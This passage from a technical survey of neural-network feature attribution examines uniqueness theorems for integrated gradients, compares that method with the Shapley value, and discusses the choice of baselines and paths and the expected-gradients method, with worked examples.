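The main result that Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed is a theorem from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). It applies to cost functions that have continuous slopes, never fall when a demand rises, and equal zero when nobody demands anything. The baseline is always zero demand, and no participant can receive a negative share. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The average may run over infinitely many paths, and its weights may depend on the demands but not on the cost function.

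Part of the reason is that the dummy and linearity axioms lead to gradients without mentioning them. Suppose two functions F and G have the same slope in feature i everywhere. Then F − G does not depend on feature i, so by the dummy axiom the feature's attribution for F − G is zero. By linearity, its attributions for F and G must be equal. Lundstrom and colleagues state as a lemma that, under these two axioms, a feature's attribution can depend only on the input, the baseline and the function's slope in that feature. The two axioms do not determine how much weight the slope at each point receives, and choosing a path is one way to decide this.

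### The argument of 2017

Citing Friedman, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" discusses one rival to integrated gradients (IG), the Shapley value, which cost-sharing theorists call the Shapley–Shubik method in this setting. The Shapley value averages over n! orders of the input features, and each order corresponds to a path along the edges of the box between baseline and input. It is therefore an average of path methods, and it satisfies all six axioms. The uniqueness claim for IG holds, at best, among methods that use a single path.

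The proof of the symmetry claim starts from a path that leaves the straight line between the baseline (0, …, 0) and the input (1, …, 1). Somewhere on this path, two features must have different values. Suppose xᵢ and xⱼ both equal a, and xᵢ then stays smaller than xⱼ until both equal b. Let g be a function that is 0 below a, rises with slope 1 from a to b, and stays constant after that, and let the model be F = g(xᵢ) × g(xⱼ). Swapping the two features doesn't change F, so they should receive equal attributions.

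To see that they do not, draw the path with xᵢ on the horizontal axis and xⱼ on the vertical axis. For a product of two features, the attribution to xᵢ is the area under the path, and the attribution to xⱼ is the rest of the square. The path runs above the diagonal from (a, a) to (b, b), so more than half of the square lies under it and xᵢ receives more than xⱼ. The feature that lags gets the extra credit because the other factor is already large when it finally rises. The path therefore violates symmetry preservation, and only the diagonal remains. (The test function printed in 2017 is faulty, since it has two different values where xᵢ is below a and xⱼ above b. The product of two g functions is, apart from a slip in one constant, the correction by Lerma and Lucas.)

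### What went wrong

Friedman's conditions do not hold for neural networks. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, its gradient can jump where a ReLU switches on or off, the baseline need not be zero, and attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that these differences make the 2017 claim about path methods false, even if the claim is taken to allow averages over monotone paths.

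The detour path from earlier shows this. Take the model F = x₁x₂ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). While x₁ rises, x₂ is 1, so x₁ receives 1. Then x₂ falls back to 0 and receives −1. On a monotone path between the same points, x₂ would stay at 0 and both features would receive 0, so no average of monotone path methods can produce (1, −1). Yet a method that takes this detour satisfies all four axioms. The problem cannot arise in Friedman's setting, because he excludes negative shares from the start. We cannot exclude them for networks, because we need negative attributions for evidence against a class.

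Allowing non-monotone paths as well might save the claim, but Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms would then be an average of path methods. They also find the same mistake in two uniqueness claims from 2020, one of them by Sundararajan and Amir Najmi.

The symmetry claim has a different gap. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, so the proof determines the path from all zeros to all ones but does not restrict the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Lerma and Lucas prove that if two features start equal and end equal, a strictly monotone, smooth path preserves symmetry between them exactly when it keeps them equal all the way. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a method that adapts its path to the model, relies on one half of this equivalence to show that it preserves symmetry.

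Lerma and Lucas construct a counterexample by adding a bend to the straight line. The bend grows with the difference between the two features' values and vanishes when they are equal. They intend the bent path to be monotone, but on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), x₁ first drops below zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another curved path that preserves symmetry and is monotone for all inputs between 0 and 1.

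Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and do not see it as a reason to give up the straight line. A more natural example is serial cost sharing, which Friedman lists among the common methods that paths generate. It raises all demands at the same rate and stops each one when it reaches its full amount. Equal demands stay equal throughout, so the method preserves symmetry. For F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 3), the serial path runs up the diagonal to (1, 1) and then raises x₂ alone to 3, which gives the attributions (0.5, 2.5). IG gives (1.5, 1.5). The six axioms give no reason to prefer either answer.

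### The repairs

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the first step with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature receives a negative attribution if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values to their actual values. The detour violates the axiom because it gives x₂ an attribution of −1, even though F = x₁x₂ stays at 0 when x₁ moves directly from 0 to 1.

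With the new axiom, Friedman's theorem extends to smooth functions and to any baseline. The proof's main trick is to add a steep linear function to the network's output, which makes the sum non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem applies to this sum, and linearity then allows the added part to be subtracted. The result also extends to ReLU networks, as long as almost all paths avoid running along the kinks. Non-decreasing positivity seems reasonable for input features, but it excludes methods that people use. IG applied to hidden units can follow paths that are not monotone, because a hidden unit's activation may rise and fall as the input moves along a straight line.

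For the second step, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn first tried a stronger symmetry axiom, under which swapping the values of two interchangeable features in both the input and the baseline must swap their attributions. This was not enough, because one can choose an unusual path for one pair of points and its mirror image for the swapped pair. Affine scale invariance does work. It requires attributions to stay the same when someone rescales or shifts a feature's units and adjusts the model to match. For example, a model that takes a temperature in Fahrenheit should give the same attributions as its Celsius version.

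Under affine scale invariance, a path method's path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) determines its path between any baseline and input that differ in every feature, because rescaling and shifting can turn one pair of points into the other. Symmetry preservation makes the first path the diagonal, and rescaling and shifting keep it straight. IG is therefore the only monotone path method with both properties. Serial cost sharing fails affine scale invariance. For the model x₁x₂ and the input (1, 3), its attributions are (0.5, 2.5). If x₂ is measured in units three times as large, the input becomes (1, 1), the model becomes 3x₁x₂, and the attributions change to (1.5, 1.5).

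Affine scale invariance is a good reason to prefer the straight line when the units are arbitrary, but it doesn't cover every change of units. If an engineer records sound in decibels, which are logarithmic, instead of in units of pressure, the straight line passes through different sounds and the attributions can change.

The theorem also still assumes a single path. The Shapley value satisfies affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity as well as the six original axioms, so the theorem excludes it only because it averages over many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction by the amount of computation that many paths require, a practical argument that does little to show which explanation is better.

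Their next theorem drops the restriction and adds proportionality, which requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The idea comes from investment, where investors should share a return in proportion to their stakes if it depends only on the total amount invested. IG is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks. If a model's output depends only on the sum of a patient's age and blood pressure, it is hard to see why we should divide the credit between them in proportion to their values.

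Another theorem uses symmetric monotonicity, an axiom that compares attributions per unit of change. If one model's slope in feature i is nowhere greater than another model's slope in feature j, then feature i must not receive more attribution per unit of change than feature j. The axiom also requires unchanged features to receive zero attribution.

| Axioms | Methods considered | What remains |
|---|---|---|
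| Linearity, completeness, dummy, non-decreasing positivity | All methods with one baseline | Averages of monotone path methods |
| Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Monotone methods with a single path | IG |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | All methods with one baseline | IG |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | All methods with one baseline, on smooth functions | IG |

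For ReLU networks, the theorem in the last row needs either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of symmetric monotonicity that does not use slopes.

### Fixing the path first

Zhang and colleagues separate two questions that the earlier theorems combine: how to divide credit along a given path and which path to use. They prove that, for a given path, the path-method formula is the only rule that meets their conditions. Besides linearity and completeness, they require that the attributions not depend on how fast one travels along the path. They also require that a feature's attribution depend continuously, and only, on that feature's own contributions along the path, meaning its slope times its speed at each moment. If these contributions are all zero, the feature receives zero.

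One more condition, called coordinate-trace separability, makes the proof short. It requires that for any feature i there is another model in which i makes the same contributions along the path and every other feature makes none. In that model, the other features have zero attribution, so by completeness feature i's attribution is the whole change in the output, which is the integral of its contributions. Since its attribution depends only on those contributions, it must be the same in the original model.

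The theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because most of it follows from the requirement that only a feature's own contributions count. But it shows that someone who accepts these axioms and dislikes a heatmap can change the path or the baseline, but not the formula. Zhang and colleagues choose the path by a separate principle and do not claim that it is the best one.

Sarpong and Commey object that every uniqueness theorem fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. This objection is fair for the 2026 result, but too strong for the theorems based on proportionality and symmetric monotonicity, which single out the straight line from among all methods with one baseline. In those theorems, the path follows from the choice of axioms. All of these theorems still take the baseline as given.

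### Integrated gradients or the Shapley value

The Shapley value is the most serious alternative to integrated gradients because it satisfies many of the same axioms. For the electricity bill, it averages the two orders and gives the same $50 and $40 as integrated gradients. The two methods disagree on other functions, as these three examples with the baseline (0, 0) show.

| Function | Input | IG | Shapley value |
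|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| x₁²x₂ | (1, 1) | (⅔, ⅓) | (½, ½) |
| min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | (1, 3) | (¼, ¾) | (½, ½) |

For x₁²x₂, the line passes through the points (α, α), where the slopes are 2α² and α². Their averages, ⅔ and ⅓, are the IG attributions. The Shapley value uses only the outputs at the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The output is zero unless both features are present, so each gets half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that for any product of powers with a baseline of zero, IG divides the output in proportion to the exponents, and the Shapley value divides it equally. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's division equitable and call the equal split naive.

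Whether their judgement is right depends on what the features are. If x₁ and x₂ are doses of two drugs, every input between the corners is a possible treatment. In the model x₁²x₂, doubling x₁ quadruples the effect while doubling x₂ only doubles it, and an explanation that ignores this leaves out something the model has learned. But suppose the features record whether a patient smokes and whether they have diabetes, each either 0 or 1. Then x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂ give the same output for every possible patient. The Shapley value gives equal shares for both models, while IG gives (⅔, ⅓) for x₁²x₂ and (½, ½) for x₁x₂. This difference comes entirely from inputs that no patient can have, such as x₁ = 0.5, so the Shapley value is the better choice for such features.

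For the function min(x₁, x₂), it is harder to say whether IG or the Shapley value is better. A workshop with one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels can build one bicycle. A manager who wants to know what limits production would prefer IG, which gives all the credit to the frame. Two suppliers dividing the proceeds might well prefer the Shapley value, which splits the credit equally.

IG also has a practical weakness on this function. It gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) but (0, 1) at the nearly identical input (1.01, 1), while the Shapley value is (½, ½) at both. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can be unstable in this way when a network contains ReLU or maximum functions, but that well-behaved gradients limit how quickly the attributions can change.

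For images, IG is usually chosen over the Shapley value because it needs less computation. A 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, and going through even one of the 10,000! orders takes 10,000 runs of the network, compared with a few hundred gradients for IG. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that the Shapley value could produce artefacts, because it mixes pixels from the input with pixels from the baseline, and some of these mixtures may look unlike anything in the training data. The same worry applies to the dimmed images that IG uses, such as a photograph at a tenth of its brightness.

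Sarpong and Commey think the question "which method is correct?" is usually ill-posed, since it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right for the bicycles, where the two answers serve different purposes. Their view is less convincing for the smoker with diabetes, because we can tell from the data which inputs can occur, and a method that relies on impossible inputs is harder to defend.

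## Choosing the baseline and the path

The uniqueness theorems do not specify a baseline, so the user must choose one, and the choice determines what the attribution explains. For example, a heatmap for the label "cat" explains why a photograph of a cat scores higher than a black image if the black image is the baseline, or higher than a photograph of a dog if that photograph is the baseline.

The choice matters even between baselines with the same output. Consider a model that compares two pixels, whose values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

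F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The output is 1 at the input (0, 1), a black pixel next to a white one. All-black, all-grey and all-white baselines each give an output of 0, so the attributions must sum to 1 for each baseline. The slope is −1 in x₁ and 1 in x₂ along the straight line from each baseline to the input. Integrated gradients (IG) multiplies each slope by the change in the corresponding pixel.

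| Baseline | Attribution to the black pixel | Attribution to the white pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (½, ½) | ½ | ½ |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Each of these answers is correct for its baseline. With a black baseline, only the white pixel had to change to produce the contrast, and with a white baseline, only the black pixel did.

### Blindness to the baseline value

The zeros in the table come from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the IG formula. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, this factor is zero and so is the attribution, however steep the slope. A black baseline therefore gives zero attribution to every black pixel, such as those in the pupil of an eye. It also reduces the attribution of dark pixels. With the same average slope, a pixel at 0.05 gets a twentieth of the attribution of a white pixel. A baseline of any other single colour, such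 as white, gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour.

The same problem arises with tabular data. Analysts often subtract the average from each feature before training, so in a medical dataset a baseline of all zeros represents an average patient. A patient with average blood pressure then gets zero attribution for blood pressure, even if the model uses that normal reading as strong evidence against a disease.

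Switching to another monotone path or to the Shapley value does not help, since both also assign zero to features that match the baseline. The zero is correct for the change from the baseline, but it misleads people who think the heatmap shows which pixels the network uses.

### What counts as a missing feature

Most users want the baseline to represent a missing feature, but a network has no input that means "missing". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examines the assumptions behind several baselines for image classifiers and connects them to this problem of missingness. The common baselines treat a missing pixel differently, and each has a different weakness.

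| Baseline | What a missing pixel looks like | What gets little or no attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | Unlit | Dark areas |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | A rough guess from its surroundings | Areas of even colour, which blurring leaves unchanged |
| Random noise | Any brightness, unrelated to its neighbours | Pixels that happen to match the noise |
| Average of the training images | As bright as that position usually is | Pixels close to the average |
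| Another photograph | Whatever that photograph shows there | Pixels where the two photographs agree |

A blurred baseline would give almost no attribution to a clear blue sky, even if the network used the sky to recognise an aeroplane. A noise baseline doesn't favour any colour, but it multiplies the slopes of neighbouring pixels by unrelated amounts, so the heatmap is noisy and changes with every draw. An average may describe something that can't exist, such as a patient who is 30% a smoker. Another photograph is realistic, but the result depends on the choice of photograph. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes averaging over several baselines as a way to keep any one of them from dominating, and expected gradients averages IG over baselines in this way.

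The Shapley value raises the same problem, because it needs an output for every group of features with the others missing. According to *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), Sundararajan and Najmi formalised how competing versions of the Shapley value correspond to different conventions for the reference, and proposed a version called Baseline Shapley. One convention gives missing features fixed baseline values, while another infers their values from the known features.

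Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. At the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the fixed-value convention gives x₁ the whole output of 1 and x₂ nothing. Under the fill-in convention, the expected output is 0.5 when we know neither feature and 1 once we know either. Each feature therefore receives 0.25, which violates the dummy axiom because the model ignores x₂. The fill-in convention is thus a poor guide to what the model uses, though it does show what someone could learn about the prediction from each feature.

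### Principles for choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a *neutral prediction*, meaning a score near zero. Users usually want an explanation of the whole score, and completeness makes the attributions sum to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. When the baseline's score is near zero, that difference is almost the whole score. The reasoning is sound, but it constrains only the baseline's score. In the two-pixel model, the black, grey and white baselines all score near zero and give three different sets of attributions.

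Martino and Tschiatschek prefer a reference of *maximum entropy*, an idea they take from a 2023 paper by Hanxiao Tan. They assume that a baseline should contain no information, and they judge this by the model's output. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. It is highest when all classes are equally likely, so for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the reference is a prediction of 0.001 for each class.

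Both steps after that first premise are open to doubt. In one of Martino and Tschiatschek's examples, the prediction's entropy changed substantially while the image still looked much like the original. An image that plainly shows a dog still contains information even if the network can no longer classify it. Equal probabilities are not always neutral either. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a prediction of 50% is alarming. Martino and Tschiatschek allow other reference predictions where domain knowledge suggests them.

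In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue for choosing the baseline input first and accepting whatever output it gives, rather than looking for an input that gives a desired output. They reason that people and networks both read an image from its pixel values, for which the implicit reference is zero, and that it is almost impossible to work back from a desired output to an input. In their example, DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and gives each a class score, still produces boxes and scores when its input is entirely black. This makes a black image a poor baseline for anyone who wants a neutral prediction, but Cui and Fan keep it and use those boxes and scores as the reference output.

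Their claim about zero is weak, since objects can also be black, and an X-ray can show bone as either white or black. Their practical worry is more convincing, because FRInGe, the method of Martino and Tschiatschek, searches for an input with a maximum-entropy prediction and does not always find one. On the classifier ResNet-50, with one limit on the step size switched off, the final predictions were on average 2.4 from the target, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 6.9 is complete certainty. The method normally uses this limit, which tended to increase the distance.

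One argument for using a *typical data point* as the baseline is that a network's outputs mean little for inputs unlike its training data. Another is that people explain an unusual result by comparing it with the usual one. Martino and Tschiatschek cite a study in particle physics in which averaging over baselines from ordinary background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. But typical examples also differ from the input in irrelevant ways. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that baselines from the training data often lead to too much attribution for the background of a photograph. This is probably because backgrounds vary so much between photographs, which makes xᵢ − x′ᵢ large there.

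A *specific contrast case* suits the question "why this rather than that?", because the baseline can be an example of "that". *GANMEX* (2021), which uses an image generator to explain one class against another, criticizes researchers for usually treating the baseline as an afterthought and filling it with a single value.

These principles can disagree badly even for a very simple model. Suppose that a model predicts heart disease from age and daily cigarettes:

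log-odds = 0.1 × age + 0.1 × cigarettes − 8

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%. A 70-year-old who smokes 20 cigarettes a day has log-odds of 1, which correspond to a probability of 73%.

| Principle | Baseline | Log-odds at the baseline | Age | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero input | Age 0, no cigarettes | −8 | 7 | 2 |
| Maximum entropy | Age 60, 20 cigarettes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
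| Maximum entropy | Age 70, 10 cigarettes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Typical person | Age 50, no cigarettes | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Contrast case | Same patient as a non-smoker | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The model is linear, so saturation and the path have no effect, and all the differences come from the baseline. The all-zero input compares the patient with a newborn. The two maximum-entropy baselines give opposite answers, so choosing between them requires another rule. A doctor deciding whether to urge the patient to quit needs the last row. A contrast case seems the best choice whenever the user can name one, because it starts from what the user wants to know.

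### Unrealistic points between baseline and input

Even when both ends of the path are realistic, the points between them may not be. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. If pregnancy is coded as 0 or 1 in patient data, the midpoint between a pregnant patient and one who isn't pregnant has a value of 0.5. Training does not ensure that a network behaves sensibly on such inputs, but IG still uses the network's gradients there.

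Points early on the path, where the image is still far from the original, can dominate the result. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, recorded where attribution accumulates along the path for 100 ImageNet photographs and found that most of the attribution from integrated gradients came from this early part. This fits the early saturation that Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2016.

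They also isolated the effect with a function of two features. They placed a small bump in the function's output, moved it around a circle centred on the origin, and attributed the output at the fixed point (1, 1) each time. The bump was always far from that point, but the attributions changed substantially when it crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point. A bump beside the line raises the slope in one feature and lowers it in the other. If the bump leaves the outputs at both ends of the line unchanged, it changes only how the total attribution is divided between the two features, so checking completeness would not reveal the problem.

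### Alternative paths

**Guided paths.** *Guided Integrated Gradients* moves the pixels with the smallest slopes first, to avoid steep and erratic regions. In its example of a flower pot, less attribution falls outside the pot. The path depends on the model, so the method does not satisfy linearity, because the average of two models generally has a different path from either one. It also lacks affine scale invariance, because changing the units changes the slopes and therefore the order in which the pixels move. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, object that avoiding steep slopes discards useful information along with the noise.

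**Blurred and coarse-to-fine paths.** A blurred path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. The attributions sum to the photograph's score minus the blurred copy's score. The path does not depend on the model, so linearity holds. However, two pixels that are equal at both ends of the path may differ along it because their neighbours differ, which can break symmetry preservation.

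Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, keep the black baseline but add the photograph's strongest patterns first. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between photograph and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, each of them a column of numbers multiplied by a row. They compared paths by adding pixels in order of attribution, removing them in the same order, and subtracting one average score from the other. Higher is better, and these are the ImageNet results for three classifiers:

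| Path | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blurred | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Along the data manifold | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path also did best in four of six comparisons on photographs of pets and flowers, and took only 16% longer than IG. Removing pixels produces unnatural images, so Kim and colleagues added a test that retrains the classifier after removing them. When they removed the half of the pixels with the highest attributions from small photographs, the retrained classifier's accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any other method. This result is better evidence than the scores in the table. In a pilot study on text, though, the spectral path did not quite match IG, and came close only with settings that made it nearly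 straight.

Kim and colleagues' method does not preserve all of IG's axiomatic guarantees, although they say it does. They prove symmetry only for flips and quarter turns of the whole image, whereas the 2017 axiom covers any two interchangeable features. For example, a model might multiply the top two pixels of a four-pixel image in which only the bottom right pixel is black. If the patterns are added one after the other to a black baseline, the strongest pattern brings the top left pixel to 1.17 and the top right one to 0.72, and the second pattern then brings both to 1. The top left pixel receives an attribution of 0.28 and the top right one 0.72, although the model treats them identically.

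**Paths along the data manifold.** Realistic images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images. This region is called the data manifold. Some methods train an image generator and keep the path among the images it can produce. This is the most direct way to avoid unrealistic inputs, but the manifold path in the table surprisingly does no better than the straight line. Unrealistic points may matter less than critics suppose, or the test may not favor realistic paths because it also uses unnatural images. These methods also depend on the generator as well as the classifier. If the generator cannot reproduce the photograph exactly, completeness holds only for its imperfect copy.

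**Paths through distributions.** Murphy and Shrestha replace each point on the path with a distribution of random images and attribute the change in the model's average output. At the start, every pixel varies widely around its usual value, and by the end it varies only slightly around its actual value. A pixel whose actual value equals its starting average can still receive attribution as its spread shrinks, which reduces the problem of pixels getting no attribution because they match the baseline.

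One test of Reveal-IG, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, removed random groups of pixels and compared the change in the model's score with the group's summed attributions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Reveal-IG scored 0.080 on ResNet-50, guided paths 0.036 and IG 0.020. Reveal-IG had a clear lead, but all the values are low. On three tabular datasets, an estimate of the Shapley value was better than Reveal-IG at predicting which features raise or lower the output. Reveal-IG took 1.1 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.165 for IG.

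Completeness now applies only to the average outputs of the first and last clouds, so the attributions do not add up exactly to the prediction for the photograph. Pixels also vary independently within each cloud, so many of the images are noisy and unrealistic. The method averages over these images rather than avoiding them.

FRInGe follows a path through predictions instead. It takes the square roots of the class probabilities, which turns each prediction into a point on a sphere, and follows the shortest arc to the maximum-entropy prediction. With two classes, the point halfway along the arc from certainty to 50–50 is 85–15. It then changes the image step by step so that its prediction roughly follows this arc, and adds up the gradients along the way.

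Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. On five of the six, FRInGe had the best average score on a test of whether the sizes of the attributions match the rise in the model's confidence as pixels are restored. For ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.597, the blurred path 0.577 and IG 0.443. The blurred path did better on the standard tests of adding and removing pixels, possibly because those tests also blur the image. FRInGe took 55 seconds per image, while IG took 2.9 seconds.

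Linearity fails here too, because the path depends on the model. Completeness holds only relative to the image that the search reaches, and on ResNet-50 the sum of the attributions still missed the total that completeness requires by 42% on average.

**Reweighting the straight line.** Two other methods from 2026 keep IG's path and change how much each part of it counts. Myana and colleagues divide each small change in output among the features with the weights

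wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope in feature i and τ controls how evenly the credit spreads. The weights sum to 1, so completeness holds, but they are never zero, so the dummy axiom fails. For the model F = x₁ with their usual setting of τ = 3, the unused feature x₂ receives 42% of the credit.

On eleven classifiers, the heatmaps were on average 47 times as stable under small input changes as the next-best method's, and matched object outlines about 24% better. Tests that depend on pixel ranking showed almost no improvement. Some of the stability may come from spreading the credit across pixels, since a completely uniform heatmap would be perfectly stable but useless.

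In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average IG over baselines spread evenly along the line from x′ to x. They prove that this amounts to multiplying the gradient at each position α by α, so gradients near x′ count for little. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output along the line, rather than to F(x) − F(x′) as ordinary completeness requires. In the one-ReLU network, the feature receives ¼ instead of 1, so part of the saturation problem returns.

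Kamalov and colleagues also prove that the method cuts the variance from random noise in the gradients to a third, and they confirm this on three small formulas. But for a linear model the method also halves the attributions, so the typical error rises by about 15% relative to the size of the attribution.

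## Expected gradients

Expected gradients (EG) explains a prediction by comparing the input with many baselines instead of one. It computes the integrated gradients (IG) attribution from each baseline and averages the results. Erion and colleagues introduced it because any single baseline is hard to justify, and because they wanted a method that needs few enough gradient computations to use during training.

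In the electricity bill example, with last month's $60 bill as the baseline, IG attributes $50 of this month's $150 to consumption and $40 to the price. With the $100 bill from a year ago as the baseline, it attributes nothing to consumption and $50 to the price. Averaging over the two baselines gives $25 for consumption and $45 for the price. These add up to $70, the difference between this month's bill and the $80 average of the two earlier ones.

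### Two averages in one

Let D be the reference distribution from which the baselines come, and p its density. Averaging IG over the baselines gives

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) p(x′) dx′

= ∫ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × [∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα] p(x′) dx′

When D is a finite dataset, the outer integral is just the average over its examples. The inner integral is also an average, over positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Since xᵢ − x′ᵢ does not depend on α, we can move it inside the inner integral and take both averages together:

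EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

Here E is the expected value when x′ comes from D and α from the uniform distribution. The quantity has not changed, but in this form we can estimate it by sampling the baseline and the position together:

1. Draw a baseline x′ from D, usually by picking a training example at random.
2. Draw α between 0 and 1, and compute the point x′ + α(x − x′).
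3. Compute the gradient at that point with one backward pass, and multiply each slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

Computing IG separately from 200 baselines, with 50 steps each, would take 10,000 gradients, whereas expected gradients with 200 draws takes 200. The estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average for any number of draws, though a single run may be inaccurate. For a fixed number of gradients, drawing a new baseline for each one usually gives a more accurate estimate than taking several points on one line, because points on the same line share a baseline and so provide partly redundant information.

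Erion and colleagues tested how many draws are enough by explaining all 1,000 examples in a synthetic dataset with 60 features. They compared the attributions from small numbers of baselines with those from all 1,000. The difference had largely levelled off by 100 to 200 baselines, so they used 200 in their benchmarks. That number is a useful starting point, but a network with erratic gradients may need more draws. The labels in the synthetic dataset were a linear function of the features. If the network learned something close to linear, its gradients hardly changed along each line from baseline to input, and most of the sampling error came from the choice of baselines.

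### What to compare with

In the version published in 2021, Erion, Janizek and Sturmfels use the whole training set as the reference distribution by default, with every example equally likely. The attributions then explain why the output for x differs from the average output over the training data. Users can choose other distributions to make other comparisons. To explain why a network classifies a handwritten digit as a seven instead of a one, they can draw baselines only from the training images labelled "one". To explain an 80-year-old's mortality risk, they can draw baselines from other 80-year-olds, so that age isn't trivially the most important feature.

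This choice can change the attributions considerably, as the heart-disease model from the previous section shows. Its log-odds rise by 0.1 for each year of age and by 0.1 for each daily cigarette, and the patient is 70 and smokes 20 a day. Suppose the adults in the data average 50 years of age and 5 cigarettes a day, and the 70-year-olds among them also average 5 cigarettes. With all adults as references, age receives 2 and smoking receives 1.5. With only the 70-year-olds as references, age receives 0 and smoking still receives 1.5. Both answers are correct, but someone who sees only the attributions cannot tell which references were used.

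EG replaces IG's choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution, although Erion and colleagues say that it eliminates the choice. The training set is a convenient default, but it reflects how somebody collected the data. If a hospital doubles the share of intensive-care patients in its reference data, every patient's attributions can change even though the model stays the same.

The 2019 paper also describes EG as modelling what it means not to know a feature's value, by integrating over a dataset. This is misleading, because EG never removes one feature while keeping the others. It replaces the entire input with another example, then moves all the features back to their original values at the same time. An EG attribution is therefore a feature's average share of the change in the model's output between other examples and this one. As with IG, the intermediate inputs can be unrealistic.

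### A product of two features

The method can be checked by hand on a small example, using calculations that do not come from the paper. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with the input (1, 1) and two equally likely baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 0).

From (0, 0), the line passes through the points (α, α). The slope in each feature equals the other feature's value, which averages ½ along the line, so each feature receives ½. From (1, 0), only x₂ changes. The slope in x₂ equals x₁, which is 1 throughout, so x₂ receives 1.

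| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (EG) | 0 | ¼ | ¾ |

The EG attributions sum to 1, which equals the output of 1 at the input minus the average baseline output of 0.

The same example shows how noisy the sampling is. A single draw for x₁ gives α when the baseline is (0, 0) and 0 when it is (1, 0). These draws have a mean of ¼ and a standard deviation of √(5/48), or about 0.32. After 200 draws, the typical error is 0.32/√200, or about 0.023, which is 9% of the attribution. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

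### Why not average the baselines first?

It would take less computation to average all the baselines into one and compute IG from that. For a linear model, this gives exactly the same answer. If F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the slope in feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ] = wᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the feature's average over the reference distribution. This is the IG attribution from the mean baseline μ.

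For a product of two features, the methods can disagree. The slope in x₁ is the value of x₂, which averages (x₂ + x′₂)/2 along the line, so the attribution to x₁ from a single baseline is

IG₁(x, x′) = ½ × (x₁ − x′₁)(x₂ + x′₂) = ½ × (x₁x₂ + x₁x′₂ − x′₁x₂ − x′₁x′₂)

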